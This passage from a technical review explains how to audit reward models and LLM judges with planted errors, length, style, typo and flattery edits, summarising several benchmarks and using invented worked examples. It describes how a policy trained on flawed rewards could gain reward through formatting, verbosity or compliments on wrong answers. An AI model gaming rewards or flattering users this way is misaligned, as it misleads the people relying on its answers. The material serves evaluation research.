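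Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 single errors in records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and graded each by the harm it could do, using rules fixed in advance. A dose ten times too high received the top grade of four, and a dose ten times too low received the next grade down. No clinician reviewed the grades, and only 12 errors had the top grade, so the study provides little evidence on whether judges react more strongly to the worst mistakes.

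Its control for false alarms is more informative. Ghafouri subtracted the share of correct records that a judge flagged from the share of faulty copies that it flagged. Six LLM judges that were given only the task and the agent's final answer flagged 56 percent of the correct records, and they flagged the faulty copies no more often. Counting only the errors they caught would have made them seem fairly good at detecting errors. When the same judges were also given the agent's actions and the data the hospital system returned, the difference rose to about 0.8 for errors that left the final answer unchanged.

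An auditor should ask what information a reward or preference model would need to detect an error. If a model receives only a prompt and an answer, and neither contains the patient's actual potassium level, then its failure to detect a wrong value is a flaw in the test.

### Where in the answer the error appears

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested whether the position of an error matters. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts that didn't need step-by-step reasoning, each at eight lengths from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They then made pairs of copies. In each pair, one copy received a false statement, which GPT-4o wrote to fit the surrounding text, and the other received a similar but true statement in the same place. A second set of pairs used harmful phrases and harmless counterparts. Since both copies contain an insertion, a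 preference model can't identify the better one just by detecting an insertion.

The number of insertions grew with length, at one per 1,000 tokens. An 8,000-token answer could therefore contain eight errors, or it could appear in eight pairs with one error each. The total of 7,200 pairs fits the second reading, because the eight lengths have 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 positions, and 36 positions × 100 prompts × 2 kinds of insertion = 7,200. If so, an error makes up a smaller share of a longer answer.

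Huang and colleagues ran the test on one reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and one LLM judge, GPT-4o. The reward model's accuracy depended little on the length of the answer, but it was higher when the error came near the end. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally became less accurate as answers grew longer. It did worst when the error was in the middle, a pattern other researchers had already seen when language models retrieve information from long texts.

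Huang and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to give more weight to the end of the text because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later. Many reward models also compute the score from their internal representation of the last token, which may contribute. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it tested only one model of each type, so its results may not hold for others.

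The pattern still affects the design of an error series. If the auditor puts the first error in the first paragraph and each later one further down, the later errors may lower the reward more just because they are nearer the end. Choosing positions at random prevents this, and comparing errors from the beginning, middle and end shows whether the reward model has the same weakness.

An LLM judge's results can also depend on whether it compares answers or rates them separately. On the main benchmark, GPT-4o picked the best answer 60.9 percent of the time when it saw the candidates together, but only 41.1 percent of the time when it rated each one separately. It often gave good and bad answers the same rating, and Huang and colleagues counted these ties as failures. A judge's whole-number ratings could therefore stay the same as errors are added, even though the judge would prefer the correct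 version in a direct comparison.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to detect than the errors language models make by themselves. For the factual part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary model answers and answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. They built three versions of the test, taking the wrong answers from only the first group, only the second, or both. Reward models were least accurate on the version with only natural errors.

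One likely reason is that a model told to make mistakes leaves other traces, such as an odd detail or a claim that doesn't fit the rest of the answer. Another is that natural errors are statements that a language model treated as plausible, and a reward model built from a similar language model may do the same.

The true gap may be larger than the test could show. Malik and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o and Claude agreed on which answer was accurate, so natural errors that both models missed could not enter the benchmark as errors.

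Good results on planted errors probably overstate how well a reward model penalizes errors in real use, so bad results are more serious than they look. To get closer to real use, an auditor can find false statements in the policy's own answers, correct each one with the smallest possible edit, and check that the reward rises. These pairs are as tightly controlled as planted ones, but someone has to find and verify the errors first.

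### Whether the score depends on truth or on agreement

A reward can fall for an incorrect answer because the answer is false or because its parts don't fit together. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes by changing the input to reward models for mathematical reasoning, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. In some tests they kept the solution the same and removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or changed its numbers at random. In others they cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They measured the size of the change in score and ignored its direction.

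Removing the question changed the scores least. Swapping it for another had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had a larger one, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Among the changes that removed text, leaving only the final answer changed the scores most. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem.

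The evidence on whether reward models use the question when scoring a solution is mixed. A written solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so a reader could often judge it without the question. But if the question's numbers change, a correct solution becomes wrong, so its score should fall. Scores react strongly to altered numbers, which suggests that reward models do compare the question with the solution when given both.

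The best-of-n results also vary with the model that writes the solutions. A small Llama model averaged 24.8 percent accuracy without selection. Using a reward model to choose the best of eight solutions raised accuracy to 35.2 percent, or to 32.2 percent when the reward model was not given the question. When it was given the wrong question, accuracy was 24.0 percent, so selection no longer helped. A stronger Qwen model solved so many problems on its own that selection added only about 2 points, so removing the question could make little difference.

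Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, separated agreement from correctness more directly. They audited the LLM judges behind CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability that counts a solution only if its final answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. They began with 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. For each one they kept the original and made four edited versions, for a total of 3,600:

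- a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning, with the correct final answer
- the last quarter of the reasoning deleted, with the correct final answer
- a wrong final answer after the original reasoning
- the same wrong answer everywhere the right one had appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support it

Scripts made all the edits, and each wrong number was close to the one it replaced. Three judges assessed every version three times, and the majority decided. R1-distill is the measure's original judge.

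| Version | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Reasoning cut short | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The wrong number in the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps depended on that number, so some of these edits may have affected only a side calculation. Most of the solutions were also very long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets.

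The last two rows don't have this weakness. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions more often when the wrong answer was spread through the reasoning than when only the final answer was wrong, even though spreading it damages more of the mathematics. They had rejected many of the wrong final answers because those answers disagreed with the reasoning above them. R1-distill did not show this pattern, but it accepted most wrong answers of either kind.

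An error series for calculations therefore needs both edits. If the auditor changes only the last line, a preference model can pass by detecting that it doesn't match the working above, which is little evidence that the model can follow the working itself. The size of the error also matters. When the wrong answer ran throughout, Qwen3.6 accepted 71 percent of wrong answers within 1 percent of the right value and 26 percent of those more than twice the right value.

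### Proofs that a compiler can check

In ordinary mathematics, someone still has to confirm that an edit broke the argument. For a proof written in the formal language Lean 4, a type checker settles this by accepting or rejecting the proof. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, used this to build 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs of competition problems, with 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error. They showed language models each pair in both orders, asked which proof was better, and gave credit only if the model chose correctly both times. Independent random guesses would earn credit 25 percent of the time.

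| Incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change to a correct proof | 46% | 28% | 16% |
| Misleading comments added to a failed proof | 52% | 34% | 24% |
| Python code instead of Lean | 72% | 100% | 48% |
| A typical language-model mistake | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| A long, elaborate but wrong proof | 60% | 2% | 10% |

CompassJudger, a model trained to judge answers, always noticed the wrong programming language but almost never preferred a correct proof to a long wrong one. An average over all five rows would hide this difference. DeepSeek-Prover was trained to write Lean proofs, but it mostly chose whichever proof came first. It was right 95 percent of the time when the correct proof came first and 10 percent when it came second. Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest model in the study, and more capable models have appeared since.

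Only the first row is a strict comparative statics check. In the other rows, the two proofs can differ in length, layout and approach as well as correctness. CompassJudger's 2 percent, for example, could come from a bias toward long proofs or from an inability to follow them.

The type checker also can't show how large the drop should be, because it rejects a proof with one wrong reference just as it rejects complete nonsense. This is why Ulusan and colleagues want learned reward models. A model that scores partial progress could give a policy something to learn from on problems it can't yet solve. How much a nearly correct proof should lose is a matter of judgement, and the auditor has to decide it in advance.

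### Too little reaction, and too much

In every failure so far, the reward hardly changes when the content becomes wrong. The opposite failure is a large drop in reward for a slip that leaves the meaning intact. A misspelled word should lower the reward somewhat for a cover letter and very little for an explanation of how vaccines work. In either case, it should lower the reward less than a false claim about the main point would.

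In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to pairs from the original RewardBench. Some edits swapped two neighbouring letters in half of all words, or replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Others paraphrased the text or changed its format. A few were adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. None of the edits should change which answer is better. The accuracy of a standard reward model Wu and colleagues trained fell from 94 to 78 percent on ordinary chat and from 87 to 66 percent on reasoning, averaged over all the edits that applied.

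These figures show that surface changes disrupt rankings, but they don't measure how much a typo lowers the reward, because Wu and colleagues usually edited both answers in a pair. Comparing an answer's reward with that of a misspelled copy would measure this. The drop can apparently be large, since the misspelled film review gained 2 points when GPT-4o rewrote its opening and corrected the spelling.

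A sensible addition to the error series is a matching series of typos, with one, two and four misspelled words in the same sentences. Comparing the two series can show that a reward model is too sensitive to spelling and not sensitive enough to factual errors, even when both lower the reward as expected. Suppose one typo lowers the reward by 0.8 and one wrong dose lowers it by 0.3. A response with the wrong dose and no typos would then score higher than a correct response with one typo.

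### When the ranking is right but the drop is too small

Other features that affect the reward can outweigh an error. In another invented example, a factual error lowers the reward by 0.2, and headings and bullet points raise it by 0.5.

| | Correct | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Headings and bullet points | 3.5 | 3.3 |

When the two answers have the same format, the correct one always scores higher, so the reward model would get 100 percent accuracy on a benchmark of such pairs. But the formatted answer with the error scores 0.3 higher than the plain correct one. A policy trained on this reward would gain more from adding formatting than from getting the fact right.

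*RM-Bench* (2024) shows this by writing right and wrong answers in three styles and comparing every combination. It reports accuracy separately for pairs where the correct answer has the more favourable style, where the styles match, and where the wrong answer has the more favourable style. In the example, these accuracies would be 100, 100 and 0 percent. The 0 percent shows that something outweighs the error, but an auditor needs the reward changes to know by how much.

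*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* measures the effects of an error and a harmless opening line in the same units. For 100 correct answers in each of four domains, it scores the original, a version with an error, a version with the opening line, and a version with both. It averages the error's effect over the versions with and without the opening line. The reward under study is based on how hard an answer is to tell apart from a reference. The error had a larger effect on this reward than the opening line in every domain, and the correct version won between 91.5 and 100 percent of the comparisons.

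One fixed line is a mild distraction, however. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* uses a harder test that makes the flawed answer about twice as long, keeps its error, and leaves the correct answer unchanged. An auditor can do the same with the whole error series by giving every faulty version the length and format that seem to raise the reward most. If the correct answer in plain text still scores highest, the penalty for errors outweighs at least those advantages.

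## Whether the reward moves with length, formatting and style

Researchers disagree about how the reward should change when an answer gets longer or turns into a list, and evidence can't settle how long an answer should be the way it can settle whether a date is wrong. The same reward model can therefore pass under one standard and fail under another.

### Three standards for length

The strictest standard is that length should have no effect on the reward. Several methods aim for this by estimating how much of a score length can predict and subtracting that part. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) collects the main results in their favour. In one experiment, a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought to a chat model. Subtracting the part of the score that length predicts raised the RewardBench results of 33 reward models by 3.11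 points on average. A similar adjustment to AlpacaEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares chat models, raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This last result uses human preferences as evidence that length should have no effect. It suggests that the judge favoured long answers more than people do, but people may also care about length.

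*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) rejects a blanket requirement of neutrality. It asks only that length make no difference when correctness stays the same, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) more generally defines an attribute as spurious if average true quality does not depend on it among answers that match on the prompt and every other listed attribute. Whether length is spurious then depends on the list. If the list leaves out completeness, longer answers may be better on average, which would make length relevant. Adding completeness could make length spurious.

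Bharadwaj and colleagues hold that a preference model should choose the longer version about as often as human readers do, whatever that rate is. One objection is that readers have biases too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness.

These standards differ on two edits, one that adds 100 words repeating the answer and one that adds a 100-word worked example. Under strict neutrality, neither edit should change the reward. The same is true under Fein and colleagues' standard if it holds only correctness fixed, but if it also holds content fixed, it doesn't cover the worked example. Under the readers' standard, the reward should probably fall for the repetition and rise for the example.

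### What readers preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared preference models with people on five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o made the edits using RATE's double rewriting, for 100 queries per attribute. The queries for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena users. Most vagueness queries were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse. Four open reward models scored both versions of each answer, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them. Three people (for vagueness, the researchers themselves) also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

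The study reports two measures. Let Δs be the reward change from the unedited version to the edited one. Let m be 1 if Δs is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if most raters preferred the edited version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) × Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |m − h|.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the edited version, and the auditor compares it with the human reference rate. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. Skew can match the human rate even when the model and the majority disagree on every pair. For example, if people prefer the edited version in only the first five of ten pairs and the reward model prefers it in only the last five, both rates are 50 percent and miscalibration is 100 percent.

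Across the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of pairs on average, and in more than 50 percent for vagueness and jargon. The last column of the table gives the disagreement rate expected if the reward models' choices were independent of people's. This rate is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), where a is the human rate and b is the model rate.

| Edit | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Miscalibration | If choices were unrelated |
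|---|---|---|---|---|
| More structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 18.8% |
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% | below 44% | 53.3% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | above 50% | 48.5% |

The limit for length follows from the average of 39.4 percent. For jargon, the reward models did no better than they would have by ignoring what makes readers accept or reject technical language.

The verdicts on lists and jargon reverse when these reward models are judged by agreement with readers instead of neutrality. The models fail a neutrality check on structure, since they chose the structured version nine times out of ten, but pass one on jargon, where they came within 3 points of an even split. Readers, however, liked the structured versions just as often as the models did, and they disliked jargon in four pairs out of five. Judged by agreement with readers, the models' strong preference for lists was correct,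 at least for short factual questions, and their apparent neutrality towards jargon was a failure.

### How much weight the human rates can bear

The raters often disagreed about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues count agreement as 1 when all three raters made the same choice and as 2/3 when only two did, leaving out ties and three-way splits. The lowest possible average is therefore 67 percent. For length it was 71.9 percent, so all three raters agreed on only about one in six of the pairs counted. Three people choosing at random among the two answers and a tie would have averaged about the same.

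The overall preference for shorter answers is still clear, because the longer version won only 30 of the 89 pairs with a majority. But the majority's choice on any single pair is weak evidence of what most readers would choose. No reward model could reach zero miscalibration against such labels, so skew is the safer measure for length.

A majority vote also exaggerates a preference. If each reader prefers the edited version with probability p, at least two out of three prefer it with probability 3p² − 2p³. A majority rate of 33.7 percent corresponds to a p of about 39 percent, and a rate of 89.5 percent to a p of about 80 percent. These estimates are rough because they assume all pairs and readers are alike. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply that lengthening should lower the reward by about 0.45 and adding structure should raise it by about 1.4. Skew can't show whether a reward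 model comes near these values, since it depends only on the sign of each reward change.

The edits changed more than the feature they were meant to change. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give for length, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that recommends 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day, hedges its claims and mentions "muscular fortification". Readers who preferred the original may have been reacting to the stiff wording. In their example of vagueness, the vague version also has a label for every point. The reward models tend to score structured responses higher, which could explain part of why they favor the vague version. For the second structure rewrite, the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the "unstructured" versions may have kept their lists.

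All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork dataset, which helps explain where they differ from readers. In the 2,500 pairs from it that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one had jargon. Jargon in ordinary data may come with real expertise, and training on such pairs doesn't push a reward model to separate the two, whereas the edit adds only the jargon. For length, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a similar finding that the longer answer is the chosen one in 56 to 63 percent of pairs across open preference datasets.

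### Long solutions to school mathematics

Fein and colleagues' standard requires answers that can get longer without becoming less correct, so they used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Five reward models scored all three texts. The table shows how often each version of the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one.

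| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar. Its 83.7 percent therefore reflects a preference for long text, which would have looked like mathematical skill on a benchmark whose correct answers were longer. The four newer reward models preferred shorter text. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

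The verbose solutions may also have been worse. Llama was prompted to "add more explanation", go through each step thoroughly and include additional context, while keeping the same answer. A small model that triples the length of a solution can easily add a muddled step or an irrelevant remark. Even without mistakes, 477 words on a school problem would annoy many readers, so a lower reward for the verbose version could match human judgment.

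Two things limit this objection. Fein and colleagues compare the verbose solution with an incorrect one, and a reader who finds a correct solution tedious should still prefer it to a wrong one. Also, when the researchers removed a direction associated with verbosity from the models' internal representations, most of the penalty disappeared in three of the four newer models. But they found that direction by comparing concise and verbose solutions of the same kind, so it may also reflect other changes the rewriting made.

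When a verbose correct solution scores below a concise incorrect one, the reward model may be penalizing verbosity or failing to detect errors in long solutions. Scoring a fourth text, a verbose incorrect solution, would help distinguish the two faults. Suppose the concise correct solution scores 3.0, the concise incorrect one 2.0 and the verbose correct one 1.8. If the verbose incorrect solution scores 0.8, the reward model gives 1 point for correctness at either length and subtracts 1.2 points for verbosity. If it scores 1.8, the reward model doesn't detect the error in the long solution.

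### Style against subtle errors

*RM-Bench* includes wrong answers in every style. In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version then raised the score to 4.66, an increase 19 times as large as the drop caused by the error.

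The benchmark has 1,327 pairs of correct and wrong answers in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers except the harmful ones, which came from an uncensored Llama model. Using the same model for both answers in a pair prevents a reward model from succeeding by recognising the stronger writer. People checked the errors in the chat answers, and automatic tests or known solutions determined which code and mathematics answers were correct. The original answers are detailed and formatted in Markdown, and GPT-4o also rewrote them as detailed plain text and as short summaries.

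RM-Bench labels its three accuracies Easy (richer style on the correct answer), Normal (matching styles) and Hard (richer style on the wrong answer). The first three rows of the table come from the 2024 results. The last row is for a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 on an older version of the Skywork data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
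| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by Wang and colleagues | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in 2024 but scored below chance on the Hard pairs, with accuracy of only 28.4 percent in mathematics and 30.7 percent in code. SOLAR, by contrast, does better when the wrong answer has the richer style.

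A reward model can therefore score high on Hard and still be influenced by style. One that always preferred the plainer answer would score 100 percent on Hard and 0 percent on Easy, even if it couldn't recognise a single error. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy better indicates how much style affects the reward, and Normal accuracy shows how well the model finds errors when style can't help or hurt. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training data, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal by 1.5. The new reward model relied less on rich style but was no better at finding errors.

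The three styles also differ in content. Correct chat answers average 351 tokens in detailed plain text and 40 as summaries, so the summaries must omit most of the content. A summary of a wrong answer may even omit the planted error, which would make the "wrong" answer acceptable. Removing Markdown was meant to preserve the content, but it shortened correct safety answers from 385 tokens to 172, far more than deleting symbols would. RM-Bench is good evidence that something about the richer versions can outweigh an error, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from length, formatting or added detail.

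Scores have risen a lot since 2024. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8 percent for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5 percent for its own LLM judge, built on Qwen3.5-27B. Since the average is the mean of the three accuracies, a lower limit for Hard accuracy follows from assuming perfect scores on the other two:

3 × 92.8 − 200 = 78.4 percent.

The best reward models therefore no longer fail this test the way the 2024 leaders did, but the improvement is uneven. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from the same family, averages 82.6 percent, so its Hard accuracy could be as low as 47.8 percent. The family's developers selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million. The Gemma model in the table was trained on older data and failed as the 2024 leaders did, which suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal.

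### Formatting that gives the answer away

The auditor knows the style of each answer in RM-Bench, but a benchmark can also contain an unintended link between style and correctness. Wu and colleagues found one in the mathematics section of the original RewardBench. Every correct solution had its final answer in a standard LaTeX box, and every wrong solution had it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore get full marks on that section by preferring boxed answers.

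To test this, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone. Accuracy fell from above 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. The reward model still ranked most pairs correctly with the format working against it, so the swap doesn't show that it ignored the mathematics. But part of the original score reflected formatting rather than mathematical ability. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that this design favours reward models trained on preference data generated by GPT-4.

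The format swap is one of the 28 edits in reWordBench. Some of the others are closer to ordinary differences in style, such as paraphrases, translation into Spanish and back, and code with renamed variables and no unnecessary spaces. Wu and colleagues trained a standard reward model, and paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points on chat and 11.8 on safety. The other edits, which include typos and odd punctuation, lowered it by an average of 15.9 points on chat and 9.1 on safety, so on safety, paraphrasing did more damage.

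Wu and colleagues also tested ten leading preference models, seven of which scored each answer separately. Of those seven, the most accurate model on the original pairs no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 edits. A developer choosing a reward model by its benchmark rank could therefore pick a different one if the benchmark's wording or format changed.

In principle, a text and its paraphrase should get similar scores. Wu and colleagues agree, but they mostly test whether the better answer still ranks first, because many edits aren't perfectly neutral. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but looks odd, so a slightly lower score would be fair. Putting them around both answers should leave the ranking the same. Testing the ranking makes the expected sign easier to defend, but some edits moved the scores drastically while barely changing accuracy. Wu and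 colleagues treat their accuracy losses as a lower bound on the problem, since such changes in score could make reinforcement learning unstable.

### Why studies of length disagree

Results for a single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, can seem to contradict each other.

| Source | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, school mathematics | The correct solution becomes longer and the wrong one stays the same | The correct solution wins 7.5 points less often |
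| Fein and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | Ordinary answers differ in length and everything else | Longer answers tend to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.27 |
| Zang and colleagues, chat | Both answers in a pair become longer | Confidence in the better answer rises, with an effect size of 0.38 |
| *Skill-RM*, RM-Bench | Correct and wrong answers appear in all three styles | Average accuracy is 92.8 percent |

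These results are compatible because the studies hold different things fixed. In the mathematics experiment, the question and final answer stay the same. In RewardBench 2, longer answers may also be more complete, which could explain a positive correlation. Zang and colleagues lengthen both answers, so their result concerns only how well the reward model separates good answers from bad ones when both are long. RM-Bench tests whether style is strong enough to reverse a ranking.

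The RewardBench 2 correlation also mixes answers to different prompts. Suppose the reward model scores all answers about history higher than all answers about arithmetic, and history questions need longer answers. The correlation would then be positive even if length had no effect on the scores for any single question. Fein and colleagues also measured correlations within prompts, using 64 candidate answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. These averaged 0.10 in absolute value across their five reward models, compared with 0.27 to 0.61 on RewardBench 2. The two sets of answers also differed, so pooling prompts may not explain the whole gap. Within-prompt correlations are the relevant ones for best-of-n selection, which compares answers to the same prompt.

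The age of the reward models also matters. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied were trained on the older Skywork data and preferred longer answers in 60.1 percent of pairs. Three of the five in the mathematics experiment came from the newer Skywork family and penalised verbosity. A general claim that reward models favour length may therefore have been true of the older generation but not the newer one. The studies also used different edits, and RATE's small length effects came from another set of answers and reward models.

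Finally, frequencies and averages can point in opposite directions. Suppose padding raises the reward by 0.1 in 80 percent of pairs and lowers it by 0.9 in the other 20 percent. Skew is 80 percent, which looks like a strong preference for padding. The average reward change is

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10,

which looks like a mild dislike. Both numbers are right. If the large losses all come from questions that need one line, the reward model may be treating length sensibly there and too generously elsewhere. An auditor should report the skew and the average together, and say whether the added words were repetition or new content.

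## Whether the reward pays for flattery and confident wording

A compliment mostly wastes the reader's time when the answer is correct, but it can make a wrong answer easier to accept. Confident wording helps the reader when the answer is right and misleads them when it is wrong. An auditor therefore has to test how the reward responds to compliments and confident wording on both correct and wrong answers.

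### Four attributes under one name

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They found five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that research had not examined how people perceive models' answers. Four attributes with different expected signs matter for a reward audit.

| Attribute | Example of an edit | Expected sign |
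|---|---|---|
| Praise | Add "What a brilliant question" | Down or not at all |
| Friendly tone | Add "Happy to help with this" | Set by readers' preferences |
| Agreement with a correct user | Confirm that 18 − 12 is 6 instead of disputing it | Up |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | Confirm that 18 − 12 is 5 instead of correcting it | Down |

A single "sycophancy effect" averages over cases where the user is correct and cases where the user is mistaken. A reward model that rightly adds a point for agreeing with a correct user and subtracts one for agreeing with a mistaken user could get the same average as a model whose scores don't depend on what the user believes.

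Praise also varies by target and subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise for the person, their effort and their work. The four chat models in the study mostly overpraised the work, for instance by calling a user's answer strong and nuanced. An auditor who only adds "You must be so smart" would miss this kind of praise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9 percent of its answers about moral reasoning and 0.3 percent of those about chemistry. Flattery tests that use only maths and science prompts therefore cover the subjects where policies seldom flatter.

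A friendly tone needs its own test because people may like it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used four studies to develop a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic an answer seems. One of its three components, excitement, was associated with positive perceptions of the AI, but another, obsequiousness, was not. If an edit makes an answer both livelier and more servile, either change could explain a rise or fall in the reward.

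Language models also appear to represent these behaviours separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the models' internal representations that correspond to praise, agreement with a correct claim and agreement with a false one. In the early layers of one Qwen model, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 this had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. Adding any one of these directions to the model's activations changed how often the corresponding behaviour occurred and had little effect on the other two.

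These were chat models, and reward models may differ. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final layer of five reward models to tell agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones. Its scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the chat and reward models, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two directions for agreement became closer again in the last layers.

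### Crossing flattery with correctness

To see whether flattery makes up for errors, the auditor writes each answer in four versions: correct and plain, correct and flattering, wrong and plain, wrong and flattering. Both flattering versions contain the same compliment, and both wrong ones contain the same error. The average scores below are from an invented example.

| | Plain | Flattering | Effect of flattery |
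|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Reward for being correct | 0.8 | 0.2 | |

Flattery adds 0.1 points to the reward for a correct answer and 0.7 to the reward for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore scores 0.8 points higher than a wrong one when both are plain, but only 0.2 higher when both flatter. Its probability of being preferred falls from 69 percent to 55 percent. A policy that makes a mistake could recover seven eighths of the lost reward by adding a compliment.

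Statisticians call the difference between the two flattery effects an interaction:

(0.9 − 0.2) − (1.1 − 1.0) = 0.6.

Subtracting along the other side of the table gives the same number: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If flattery added the same amount to every answer, the interaction would be zero. The reward model would still be faulty, but flattery would not reduce the penalty for errors.

A ranking benchmark would miss this problem because both correct versions outscore both wrong ones. A test that added compliments only to correct answers would find an effect of 0.1, which an auditor might dismiss as negligible. The average effect also depends on the share of correct answers. For the same reward model, it is 0.4 if half the answers are correct and 0.16 if nine tenths are. The auditor should therefore report all four scores.

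### Testing agreement means changing the prompt

An auditor can easily add a compliment to any answer, right or wrong. Agreement is harder to isolate, because if a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, an answer that agrees is also wrong. To separate the effect of agreement from the effect of being wrong, the auditor has to keep the answers fixed and change the user's claim.

A different claim makes a different prompt, and raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so the auditor compares gaps instead. Let G be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one under the same prompt. If a reward model gives a fixed bonus A to whichever answer agrees with the user, then

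- with no claim from the user, the gap is G
- when the user suggests the correct answer, the gap is G + A
- when the user suggests the wrong answer, the gap is G − A.

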